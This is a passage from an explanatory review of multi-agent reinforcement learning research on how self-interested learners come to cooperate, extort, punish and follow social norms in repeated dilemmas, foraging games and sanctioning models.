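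When Meulemans and colleagues let LOLA learners look 20 updates ahead instead of a few, the learners earned less. This happened because a LOLA learner starts its prediction from the partner's actual parameters. After a few predicted updates, the predicted partner still resembles the real one, which is itself trying to shape the learner. After 20, the predicted partner has learned to give in. Each learner therefore tries to extort the other, and neither gives in. *COLA* (2022) had already criticised LOLA for assuming that the partner is an independent learner even when it is another LOLA learner.

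The agents with long memories are closer to generic learners, but their designers still had to train them differently from their partners. The independent learners updated after every batch of games, while the long-memory agents updated only after a whole series. Their update also had to account for the partner learning from many parallel games at once, because an action in one game could change the partner's behaviour in all of them. Without this correction, agents with the same kind of network ended up defecting on each other.

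### Cooperation from ordinary reward learning

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this special treatment in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their experiments come closest to showing that generic learners can learn to cooperate in a repeated dilemma.

The game is a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of a donation game in which b = 2 and c = 1. A learner plays half of its games against another learner and half against a player with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues draw each probability at random between 0 and 1. The learner isn't told whom it is facing, so it has to work this out from what happens in the game.

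One type of learner used a standard actor–critic method and a small recurrent network that could remember the whole game. Its reward was its own payoff, and its update did not include the partner's payoffs or learning. Over ten runs, these learners learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Learners that played only other learners ended in mutual defection. So did learners that were told at the start of each game whether they faced another learner and, if not, the fixed player's exact probabilities. Cooperation therefore depended on both having varied partners and having to find out who each partner was.

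Training against varied partners rewards a learner for testing each one and adjusting. A simpler case is a fixed partner that cooperates with one random probability after the learner cooperates and another after the learner defects. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the first probability is more than 50 percentage points higher than the second, which is true of one such partner in eight. The learner does better by defecting against the rest. A network with memory can test its partner and adjust within a single game, without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Weis and colleagues confirmed that learners trained only against the random strategies adapted to each new partner in this way.

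An agent that adapts can be extorted. Weis and colleagues froze the parameters of one of these adaptive agents and trained a new learner against it. The new learner found a strategy that led the adaptive agent to cooperate on unfair terms. The actor–critic version earned an average of about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Each one's attempts at extortion led the other to cooperate more within a game. Learning between games reinforced this, so both became more cooperative over time. All of this happened together in the mixed pool. Partway through training, the learners tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later, but they mostly defected against fixed players that didn't reciprocate.

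This also explains why identifying the partner prevents cooperation. A learner that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for those games, and that policy need not adapt to the partner's behaviour. Neither player can then gain by trying to influence the other during the game, and both have the same incentive to defect as ordinary independent learners.

The evidence for the actor–critic learners is weaker at one step, because when two actor–critic extorters trained only against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back to mutual defection. The mixed pool may prevent this by continuing to reward adaptation. Weis and colleagues also searched over learning rates and other settings for each experiment and reported the best-performing ones, so it's unclear how often the method would work with settings chosen in advance.

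### The version with pretraining

The main demonstration of each step used a second type of learner, which differs from the actor–critic learner in important ways. Its network first learns to predict actions, observations and rewards from 200,000 games between random fixed players. To choose an action, the learner uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds. It then adjusts the network's predicted probability of each action according to the reward that follows in the simulation:

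new probability ∝ predicted probability × e^(0.01 × estimated reward)

Raising an action's estimated reward by 10 points increases its relative probability by only about a tenth, so at first the learner acts much like the players in its pretraining data. After each of 30 phases, it trains a new network on all the games so far.

This learner's starting behaviour therefore comes from predicting what others did, which is a form of imitation. Because the players it copies are random, it has no initial preference for cooperation, but it can already respond to a partner's last move in many ways that an untrained network would have to discover.

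Pretraining also makes one comparison harder to interpret. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players from this learner's training, they also replaced the pretraining games with random sequences of actions, and either change could have caused the return to defection. For the actor–critic learner, they removed only the fixed players, so that result is better evidence that learners without any imitation need varied partners.

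### Are varied partners a hidden aid?

The four methods differ in what they require from the designer.

| Method | Information about the partner during training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters or an estimate of them, and its rewards | An assumption about how it learns |
| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards | An assumption about how it chooses, and the weight β |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Its actions over many games | Partners that learn faster than the agent does |
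| Weis and colleagues' actor–critic learners | Its actions in the current game | Random fixed players in half of all games |

The last method builds nothing social into the learners, but it depends on a design choice about their surroundings, since they defect unless they train in a mixed pool. Meulemans, who also worked on the later study, told VentureBeat that developers "should implement a 'mixed pool' training routine".

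Weis and colleagues' random players are still a much weaker aid to cooperation than partners who already follow the cooperative strategy, like the two fixed reciprocators in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment. On average, the random players are no more likely to cooperate after a learner cooperates than after it defects, so they reward defection more often than cooperation.

However, some of these random players happen to reciprocate, and this may be essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich's learners met no reciprocators, whereas the random pool includes a few, enough that learners benefit from finding out how a partner responds. An experiment could test whether reciprocators are needed by keeping the fixed players varied but removing those that respond to cooperation. If learners still came to cooperate, variety alone would be enough.

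People and animals also meet varied partners without anyone arranging it, so the need for variety doesn't make the result artificial. The fixed players are less natural, because they never change, however badly they do. If everyone learned, partners who kept being exploited would adapt, and the variety might disappear along with the reason to test new partners. Meulemans and colleagues' mixed group has a similar limitation, because it always includes independent learners. Neither study shows that a population of learners can maintain the variety that its cooperation depends on.

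Both studies come from the same Google team, and Weis and colleagues tested their method only in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms such as GRPO, a policy-gradient method widely used for language models. Piche and colleagues used a version of GRPO, without random fixed players, to train the language models that became greedy. Their result fits what Weis and colleagues found without a mixed pool, but it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

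### Larger groups

In a larger group, reciprocity has less effect on each partner. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and gives every other player 2, and one reciprocator cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the last round. In a two-player game, a partner that switches from defecting to cooperating gains 2 from the reciprocator's response, more than the 1 it gives up. In a five-player game, one player's switch changes the share by only a quarter, so it gains 0.5, less than the 1 it gives up. The reciprocator could instead cooperate only if all four others did, but then a single accidental defection would end its cooperation with everyone.

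In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested opponent shaping in four kinds of games with three to five players. They used LOLA and long-memory agents that learn over many games, like those of Meulemans and colleagues. When one long-memory agent played with two independent learners, it exploited them in every game, and total rewards were usually higher than when all three players were independent learners. The benefit shrank as the number of players grew.

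Adding more shapers didn't reliably help. In the prisoner's dilemma, total rewards were highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, they exploited the remaining independent learners too heavily. In games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited, two shapers in a group of three coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but larger groups failed to coordinate. Souly and colleagues' shapers differ from Weis and colleagues' learners, so these results don't show that a mixed pool would fail in groups, but any method that relies on influencing individual partners faces the same difficulty.

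The group version of Advantage Alignment replaces the partner's advantage with the sum of everyone else's. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same formula. The sum doesn't distinguish players who helped the learner from those who harmed it. If one player exploits the learner, the extra term favours actions that hurt the others as a group, including those who cooperated.

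Duque and colleagues nevertheless got good results with this version in a seven-player apple-harvesting game, similar to the one where Perolat and colleagues' players learned to drive each other away. They chose their best agent from ten training runs and tested five copies of it alongside two greedy players. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit others scores 1, their agents scored 1.63 and the best alternative method scored 0.94.

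How the agents achieved this depended on β, the weight of the extra term. At 0.5, agents in most runs harvested greedily. At 1, which gave the best score, agents guarded their own bushes and used a beam against anyone who approached. At 2, agents in most runs moved between bushes and left some apples on each so that more would grow. This last strategy earned the group the most when everyone followed it, but greedy players could exploit it.

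## What changes when others already enforce a norm

Reciprocity works poorly in larger groups because a player who stops cooperating in response to defection also hurts those who cooperated. A sanction can instead target only the defector. If others already punish defectors, a self-interested learner can earn more by cooperating, even in a single round.

### How a sanction changes the sums

In the four-player public goods game, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player. A player who keeps all 20 tokens therefore ends up with 10 more than if they had contributed them, whatever the others do. Contributing becomes the better choice if the expected sanction for each token kept is more than half a token.

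Suppose the others fine anyone who contributes nothing, and the fine is 12 tokens. The table shows what the player ends up with.

| | Others contribute everything | Others contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes everything** | 40 | 10 |
| **Contributes nothing, no fine** | 50 | 20 |
| **Contributes nothing, 12-token fine** | 38 | 8 |

With the fine, contributing is better by 2 tokens in both columns. If players who withhold aren't always fined, the fine has to be larger. A fine of 20 tokens works only if withholding is fined more than half the time. Mistakenly fining contributors weakens the incentive, which depends on how much more a player loses in fines by withholding than by contributing.

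A reliable fine removes several of the obstacles that lead independent learners to defect. Because the fine arrives in the same round, it lowers the reward a learner expects from keeping its tokens. The learner can therefore learn to contribute even if it has no memory and doesn't value later rewards. The first player to contribute also benefits, because it ends up with 10 tokens instead of the 8 it would have if it didn't contribute. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes norms as a "soft constraint", because agents can still break them but usually do better by complying.

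All of this assumes that somebody imposes the fines, although punishing others usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. Two groups of researchers avoided this second-order free-rider problem, one by rewarding punishment and the other by making it automatic, and studied what learners do under a norm that is already enforced.

### A taboo on a poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a foraging game in which agents have to learn both to enforce a taboo and to obey it. Berries of 24 colours grow in a small two-dimensional world. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, berries start giving it only 1 point each, and it gets no other sign that it was poisoned.

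Agents can also fire a beam that takes 35 points from the agent it hits and 20 from the agent that fires it. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents can see. Whoever hits a marked agent receives an extra 35 points, and the hit removes the mark.

| Agent hit | Punisher | Agent hit loses | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unmarked** | −20 | 35 | −55 |
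| **Marked** | +15 | 35 | −20 |

Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode of 1,000 steps. Each agent had its own neural network, started with random behaviour, and learned only from its own points, using an actor–critic method. Nothing in the learning rule made the agents copy one another. No berry was taboo in the first condition, the poisonous berry was taboo in the second, and one harmless berry was also taboo in the third.

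### How often punishment has to follow

A taboo berry gives an agent 4 points and a hit takes away 35. Punishment therefore deters an agent from eating the berry only if eating it raises the chance of a hit by more than 4/35, or about 11.4 percentage points.

The threshold depends on how soon punishment comes, because the agents' discount factor was 0.99 per step. A hit that comes 50 steps later counts as only 21 points, so p has to be above 19 per cent. After 100 steps the threshold is 31 per cent, and after about 216 steps even certain punishment no longer deters.

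An agent that skips a taboo berry soon finds another berry, because berries are plentiful. If the detour loses it only 1 point, a 3 per cent chance of an immediate hit is enough to deter it.

Punishment also has to be accurate, because p is the difference between a marked agent's chance of being hit and an unmarked agent's. If those chances are 30 and 20 per cent, eating the taboo berry raises the risk by only 10 percentage points, which isn't quite enough to offset 4 points.

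One hit clears the mark, so agents that can commit several violations before being hit are harder to deter. An agent that eats eight taboo berries before anyone hits it gains 32 points from the berries and loses 35 from the hit. With nine berries, it gains 36 points, one more than it loses.

Punishing accurately also benefits the punisher. Hitting a marked agent earns it a reward worth almost four berries, but hitting an unmarked one loses it the equivalent of five. An agent that fires without looking at the marks therefore gains only if more than 57 per cent of the agents it hits are marked.

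### Enforcement comes before compliance

The table shows what happened in the three conditions. The group's total reward already includes the cost of punishing.

| Condition | Time agents spent poisoned | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| **No taboo** | Did not fall | Lowest once early learning was over |
| **Taboo on the poisonous berry** | Fell | Higher than with no taboo |
| **Added taboo on a harmless berry** | Fell faster and further | Highest in the middle of training |

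The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, which quickly raised the group's reward. They then got better at finding and hitting marked ones, so successful punishments rose. They began to avoid the taboo berries only after that, and punishments fell because fewer agents were breaking the rule.

The deterrence threshold helps explain this order. Until other agents hit violators often enough, and more often than they hit non-violators, an agent earns more by eating taboo berries than by avoiding them. Once enforcement passes that threshold, the same learning rule that led agents to eat every berry leads them to avoid the taboo ones.

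To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues copied them at different stages of training and stopped the copies from learning further. They put each copy in a room containing only a berry or another agent, and timed how long it took to eat the berry or hit the agent. Agents from both taboo conditions had learned to avoid the poisonous berry, and those from the third condition also avoided the harmless taboo berry. Agents trained without a taboo kept eating the poisonous berry.

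Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. With one taboo, the correlation across 15 populations was −0.79. With two taboos it was −0.39, which could be due to chance. The same pattern would appear if some populations learned everything faster, so this correlation is weak evidence that early punishment caused later compliance. Comparing the conditions gives better evidence because the researchers changed only the taboos between them.

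### Why a pointless rule can help

In the fourth and fifth tenths of training, groups in the third condition, which had both taboos, clearly earned more than groups with only the useful one. They did so even though their agents gave up a harmless food and every punishment for eating it lowered the group's total by 20 points. In the sixth tenth, the advantage was smaller and not significant after correction for ten comparisons.

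Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between punishing and complying. An agent punishes by noticing a marked agent, chasing it, aiming and firing, and these steps are the same whichever berry the target ate. To comply, it has to learn to recognise each taboo berry separately. A second taboo produces more marked agents early in training, so everyone gets more practice at punishing. The group then enforces the useful taboo better, and its members learn sooner to avoid the poison.

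Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity*, had earlier introduced the term "silly rules" for rules with no discernible direct effect on welfare. They found that such rules make a system of norms more robust when something shakes people's confidence in it, because more rules give a group's members more chances to see whether anyone still enforces them. In the berry game, silly rules help by giving agents practice at punishing rather than information about enforcement, and the benefit largely disappears once the agents know how to punish.

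An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), tested when the extra taboo helps most. The taboo tended to help more in larger groups, where agents see more violations and travel less to punish them. It also tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, either because there were more kinds of berry or because the poison acted later. But none of these trends was steady. For example, the benefit was largest with eight players and smaller with nine or ten.

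The 2020 version also found that some populations with only the useful taboo learned to punish accurately but later went back to hitting unmarked agents, while populations with both taboos did not relapse.

As Köster and colleagues say, a benefit to the group doesn't explain why human societies have so many arbitrary rules. Silly rules might also survive as signs of group membership, or because people can't tell which of their inherited customs matter. For instance, some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, by making niacin easier to absorb, but the cooks generally explain the practice only as a tradition.

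### What the experimenters supplied

The berry game isn't a social dilemma. Food is so plentiful that agents hardly compete for it, and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. If an agent eats a berry every ten steps, the poison lowers its income by 0.3 points per step. Discounted for the 100-step delay, this loss still adds up to about 11 points, nearly three times the reward for eating the berry. An agent that knew which berry was poisonous would avoid it even without a taboo.

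The agent struggles to learn which berry is poisonous because, by the time the poison acts, it has eaten many other berries of many colours. The training method may have made this harder, because it divided each agent's experience into sequences of 100 steps, so the poisonous berry and the first drop in reward never fell in the same sequence. The taboo leads agents to do what was already in their own interest by replacing a loss that is late and hard to trace with an earlier, larger one.

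The harmless taboo berry is more informative about social dilemmas. Eating it earns 4 points and does the eater no harm, so the only reason to avoid it is that others punish agents for eating it. Agents still learned to avoid it. An agent that cared only about its own points would have faced the same choice if the berry had harmed other agents. Enforcement can therefore stop self-interested learners from doing something that earns them points, as a norm against defection must, but it would work equally well for a norm that helped nobody.

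The game also marked offenders in a way any agent could see, so the agents did not have to decide what deserved punishment. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official could publicly declare an act unlawful but left enforcement to ordinary citizens.

Icelanders had to be willing to enforce the law, however, and in the berry game the designers supplied the motive by giving agents a 35-point reward for hitting a marked agent. The researchers call that reward "hefty" and acknowledge that they have not shown how punishment evolves. The reward could represent goods that the punisher seizes, in which case the agents are self-interested. It could also represent satisfaction at punishing wrongdoers, which would make it a pseudoreward and the agents socially motivated.

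In the first condition, where no berry was taboo, every hit lost the punisher 20 points, and agents gave up using the beam faster than in either of the other conditions. So if hitting a marked agent had also lost them 20 points instead of earning them a reward, agents who learned only from their own rewards would probably have stopped enforcing the taboo too.

### Roles that nobody wants

*The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) applies sanctions to a real social dilemma, in which a group needs some of its members to do unpaid work. Its learners are much simpler than the berry foragers. Each is an ε-greedy learner without memory, with one estimate for each role it could take. It cannot copy others, so it can learn to cooperate only through its own rewards.

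In one of the two games, a hundred individuals live on a ten-by-ten grid whose edges join up, so that everyone has eight neighbours. Each individual chooses to be a forager, hunter, cleaner or soldier. Hunters receive 6, more than foragers, but only if enough of their neighbours hunt too. Cleaners and soldiers receive nothing. Without a cleaner nearby, waste builds up and reduces everyone's payoff, and without a soldier nearby, raiders may take all of it.

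The other game is set on a shared pasture. Herders can graze it greedily or considerately. Workers earn nothing, but they can make the grass grow faster. Where herders use up the grass completely, it never grows back.

A norm in this model is a table with a row and a column for each role. Each entry is the amount of reward that someone in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. These sanctions transfer reward between individuals without changing the total, and nobody can give or lose more than they have.

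Under one successful norm for a settlement with heavy waste and no raids, hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and pay 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner.

The first rule lets individuals discover one at a time that hunting is worthwhile. Without sanctions, someone who tries hunting among foragers catches nothing, and at least five individuals would have to try it at once to find out that it is worthwhile. Under the rule, a lone hunter surrounded by eight foragers can take up to 11.6 from them, if they have that much, so hunting is rewarded even before any hunt succeeds.

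The second rule makes cleaning worthwhile. A cleaner with eight hunters around it receives 4.8 instead of nothing, and each hunter keeps 5.4 of its 6 if that is the only cleaner nearby. A hunter that became a second cleaner would receive 4.2 from the seven remaining hunters, so it does better to keep hunting. The original cleaner might earn more by hunting for a short time, but if it never went back to cleaning, the waste would eventually cancel the whole 6.

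Without sanctions, every self-interested learner in the settlement became a forager. In the pasture, they all grazed greedily and soon destroyed the grass. With sanctions, the same kind of learner took on the unrewarded roles, and cleaners and soldiers spread out so their service areas overlapped little. In the pasture, some individuals became workers even when the work itself did nothing for the grass, which was still useful because they weren't grazing while they worked.

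Yaman and colleagues also tested pure altruists, which were rewarded only for their neighbours' average payoff, and a mixed type, whose reward gave equal weight to its own payoff and its neighbours'. Both did better than selfish learners without sanctions, but worse than selfish learners with them. One likely reason is that many things besides an altruist's own role affect its neighbours' payoffs, so it gets an unclear signal about which role helps, whereas a sanction rewards a particular role directly. Groups whose roles the researchers assigned through a separate search did best, and the groups with sanctions came closest to them.

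The comparison gave sanctions one advantage, because the researchers had searched for norms that worked well in each environment but used a fixed formula for the altruists' rewards. A similar search over how much each individual should care about its neighbours might have narrowed the gap.

### Compulsory sanctions and norms chosen for the group

Individuals in this model can't choose whether to sanction. If the table gives an amount they can afford, they must pay it or take it. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a second norm that obliges everyone to enforce the first. They note that with compulsory sanctions and a suitable table, a group can train its members to do almost anything, good or bad.

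They find a suitable table by trial and error at the level of the whole group. The search starts with random amounts, changes some of them, and lets a group of new learners live under the result. It keeps the new norm only if

average payoff of the group − λ × number of rules

is higher than before. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours simple norms. The individuals are self-interested, but this criterion counts everyone's payoff, so a concern for the group enters the model through the choice of norm.

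The researchers interpret the search as competition between groups with different norms, as in Henrich and Boyd's argument. But they simulate only one group at a time, so no rival group can defeat or copy it. They assume that better norms replace worse ones.

Even this search usually failed in two of the five pasture environments. With λ set to 0.2, only 4 of 30 searches in one and 7 of 30 in the other found a norm that preserved the grass. The preference for simple norms contributed to these failures, because average payoffs in both environments were higher without it. In the other three, it made no significant difference to payoffs, and it reduced some norms from more than eight rules to one.

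Superfluous rules therefore brought no visible benefit here, unlike in the berry game. This fits Köster and colleagues' explanation that silly rules help by giving individuals practice at sanctioning. Extra rules can't improve sanctioning that is already automatic.

A norm also has to suit how its followers learn. The preprint *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022) took norms that the search had found for learners with a learning rate of 0.1 and tested them on learners with other rates. Learners with a rate of 0.01 usually reached similar results, but more slowly. Those with a rate of 0.5 mostly did worse, perhaps because they settled on a role before trying the others enough. Repeating the search for these two rates produced norms that worked about as well as the originals.

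### Learning what the norm is

The berry foragers had about a billion training steps to learn what others would punish. A newcomer to a real group has to learn this much faster, preferably by watching others get punished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents based on large language models can do this.

Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a simulated setting, such as a café or a clothing store, with its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community has a hidden norm that the newcomer can't guess from general knowledge, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. When anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them for one step. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses reward. After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then test the newcomer in new situations with that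 belief fixed.

The best model completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3 per cent of test episodes. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from what happened to others. Further training improved their results somewhat but did not make them much better at learning from others.

These agents mostly reason from text and don't adjust their networks as they go, so the result provides little direct evidence about reinforcement learning. But a basic reward learner has a similar weakness, since it learns nothing from another agent's punishment without some extra mechanism.

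*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer the rules from how everyone else behaves and then follow them. The experiments involve no sanctions, so agents can learn the content of a norm without punishment. But the designers built in these agents' willingness to comply, whereas the berry foragers learned it from their rewards.

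### Where the enforcement comes from

In each of the studies with sanctions, something other than the individual learners provided part of the norm.

| Study | Who decides what is wrong | Why anyone sanctions | What individuals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The experimenters | It earns the punisher 15 points | To punish, then to comply |
| Yaman and colleagues | A search for high group payoff | They have no choice | Which role to take |
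| Li and colleagues | The experimenters | The simulation does it automatically | What the norm forbids |

Self-interested learners without any tendency to copy can thus learn to obey a norm, and in the berry game they also learned to enforce one. They did not decide what the norm should be, and none learned to enforce it when doing so reduced their total reward. The hunters in the settlement gave cleaners part of their own rewards, but only because this transfer was built into the model.

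Köster and colleagues suggest several ways a reward for punishing might have arisen among people. Someone who helps a victim retaliate may earn the victim's gratitude. A few people may punish together once they have signalled to each other that enough of them are willing. Or, as Henrich and Boyd proposed, a weak tendency to conform may be enough to make people punish what others punish. Only the last needs an imitation bias, but the berry game doesn't test any of them.

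Yaman and colleagues argue that their norms have to evolve at the level of the group, because individuals would not keep up the sanctions if they were free to choose. For example, if one of the eight hunters around a cleaner stops paying it, that hunter keeps an extra 0.60 each round. The cleaner's income drops only from 4.8 to 4.2, so it will probably go on cleaning. But every hunter has the same reason to stop, and if all eight do, the cleaner earns nothing.

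## Whether learners can establish a norm themselves

Punishing raises the same difficulty as paying the cleaner, because each player would rather leave it to the others.

### Why punishing is itself a dilemma

Suppose one of the four players in the public goods game contributes nothing. Each of the other three can fine that player 6 tokens by giving up 2 of their own. Withholding earns the free-rider 10 extra tokens, so deterring it takes at least two fines. If the free-rider starts contributing all 20 tokens, each of the others receives 10 more per round.

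| Others who already fine | What one more fine achieves | Effect on the player who adds it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The free-rider loses 6 and goes on withholding | −2 |
| One | Withholding no longer pays | −2 now, +10 in each round after the free-rider changes |
| Two | Nothing, because withholding already didn't pay | −2 |

Adding a fine benefits the player who adds it only if exactly one other player is fining. If nobody else is, the player loses 2 tokens and gains nothing. Any one player can also stop fining when everyone does it, because the free-rider is still better off contributing. Even when exactly one other player is fining, the player loses the 2 tokens at once and gains the 10 only after the free-rider has learned, so an independent learner can easily miss the connection.

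Punishing people who fail to punish others raises the same problem again, as Henrich and Boyd pointed out, because someone has to enforce that punishment too. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe one way to limit this regress. Everyone is supposed to pay into a fund for fines before the game starts, so the group can identify anyone who doesn't pay even if nobody later defects, though it still needs a reason to act against them.

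### Free to punish, with nothing added

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether reward learners solve this problem unaided. Five deep Q-learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, ten rounds at a time, and could punish after every round. Depending on the version, they could punish their own partner, a player from a game they had not taken part in, or both.

Every agent also had a public reputation. It rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. It fell by 1 when the agent defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In half the versions, agents used these reputations to choose their partners. Many theorists expect this to solve the second-order free-rider problem, because a punisher who gains a good reputation should attract better partners.

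Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from its target. The experimenters then gave points to anyone who had punished a defector. When they gave 7, so that the punisher lost a net 3, no group learned to punish and every group ended in defection, whether or not learners could choose their partners. When they gave 12, so that the punisher gained a net 2, every group came to cooperate.

This was a hard test for reputation. Agents chose partners only once every ten rounds, so a punisher had to wait for any benefit. The benefit was also small at first, since a popular agent only got to play more games, mostly against defectors. The network that decided whether to punish did not receive reputations as input, because including them had led to more defection in trials. The benefits of a good reputation did not make up for a loss of 3, but a more valuable reputation might.

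Even a net reward for punishing defectors works only while there are defectors to punish. Among agents that could punish only their own partners, punishment became rarer as cooperation spread, and about a tenth of the population kept defecting. Early on, these agents also often punished cooperators, which kept cooperation low until about episode 350 of 2,000. Agents that judged other agents' games cooperated more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, and their groups earned less in total.

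All these agents learned to enforce a norm, but they did not learn which norm to enforce, because the experimenters had already decided that punishing a defector was just and punishing a cooperator was not.

Players sometimes have a selfish reason to attack each other, even when they get no added reward for attacking. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of removing a competitor, which is what drove the players in Perolat and colleagues' apple game. But a player who attacks to get more apples will hit anyone in the way, including players who harvest with restraint. Such attacks become a norm only if the group starts to aim them at the same behaviour.

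### From scattered hits to a shared target

Vinitsky and colleagues designed their learners to establish a norm themselves, and tested them in two games in which players have to do unrewarded work and agree on which work to do.

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries. Players can replant a site in another colour, but planting takes time they could spend eating. Each colour grows faster the more sites it has, so planting every site in one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Half of the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. If everyone eats an equal share, their relative rewards are as follows.

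| What the sites grow | Players who prefer red | Players who prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |

The second game is a version of Clean Up in which two kinds of pollution stop apples from growing. Cleaning both equally achieves nothing, so players have to concentrate on one.

In both games, players can fire a beam at anyone nearby. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. Another hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it for 25 steps. The player who fires loses a step in which it could have moved but no points, so the second-order problem is milder here than in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment. Players also take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and turn grey when they have been eating without working, so anyone can see who has been free-riding.

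Unlike ordinary learners, these learners share a public record of sanctions. Whenever one player has another within range, the record stores what the first player saw and whether it fired. Not firing counts as approval. Rewards and strategies stay private.

Each learner also trains its own classifier on this record. The classifier is a neural network that takes a single image and estimates the probability, Ψ, that the group would punish the player in it.

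Finally, each learner receives a pseudoreward for firing in line with its classifier:

- +α if it fires and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it fires and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't fire

In the berry game, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, while a berry was worth 1 or 2 points. In Clean Up, α was 1 and β was 2, while an apple was worth 1 point. Because β is twice α in both games, a player that fires indiscriminately gains only if its classifier predicts disapproval in more than two-thirds of cases.

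At the start of training, players fire partly at random and partly to win a berry from a rival. Suppose they fire at grey players in 3 per cent of opportunities and at coloured players in 1 per cent. The training procedure gives hits and non-hits equal total weight, however rare hits are. The classifier therefore learns to predict disapproval wherever hits are more common than average, so here it predicts that the group will disapprove of grey players. Firing at them now earns a bonus, so players do it more often, and the recorded difference grows. Eventually, grey players lose so much time and reward that working becomes the better choice.

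Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect, but they don't fully explain which pattern takes hold. Free-riders may get hit more often from the start because they spend their time near ripe food, where removing a rival is most useful.

### A norm that nobody prefers

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, and compared their learners with the same learners without the pseudoreward. In the berry game, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the sites on average. In Clean Up, groups concentrated on one kind of pollution. Groups with the pseudoreward earned more in both games, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment and excluding the pseudoreward itself.

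Players earned more because they changed whom they hit, not because they fired less. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up. In the berry game, players became more likely to hit someone who was free-riding or planting a different colour than someone planting the dominant one. A learner could therefore discover from its own rewards that planting the dominant colour made it less likely to be hit.

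Individual runs varied widely, and one group in the berry game later went back to free-riding. Several groups settled on blue, which is nobody's favourite. As the table of rewards shows, changing from all blue to all red would double the reward of half the players and leave the others no worse off. But if only one player started planting red, other players would hit them for it, and the red planting would also slightly slow the growth of the blue berries.

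Blue is still much better for everyone than an even mix, so these groups had partly solved their problem. The mechanism amplifies whatever pattern appears early, without comparing the available norms. Henrich and Boyd relied on competition between groups for that comparison, but these groups had no others to compete with. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their learners might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

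Three further experiments in Clean Up, with ten runs each, tested parts of the design.

In the main experiments, the researchers stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps in Clean Up and 100 million in the berry game. When they let the classifiers continue, group reward rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once players stop free-riding, the record no longer contains examples of anyone punishing it, and the classifier loses the ability to recognize it as disapproved behavior. Another is that players still hit cooperators by accident, and the classifier starts to treat those hits as disapproval. In either case, these groups could form a norm themselves but needed the researchers to stop the classifiers' learning in order to keep it.

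When each learner trained only on sanctions it had seen itself, groups did better than groups of ordinary learners but worse than groups with the full public record. Sarkar and colleagues consider the reliance on public sanctions the method's main practical weakness, because people in real life see few of the sanctions others receive.

The last experiment set both α and β to 0.9, less than the value of an apple, so hitting the wrong player could be worthwhile if it won the attacker an apple. Group reward fell slightly but remained above that of ordinary learners.

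### Is this conformity applied to punishment?

The pseudoreward looks much like a conformist bias. It gives a learner a bonus for punishing those whom others punish, even if doing so has never brought it food. It also offsets the small loss from punishing, which is the role Henrich and Boyd gave to conformity.

On the other hand, learners plant red because others fire at them when they don't, and any self-interested learner could learn that. They get no bonus for planting what others plant. The bonus they do get also doesn't penalize a learner that never fires, even if everyone else is firing, whereas a tendency to conform would push it to join in.

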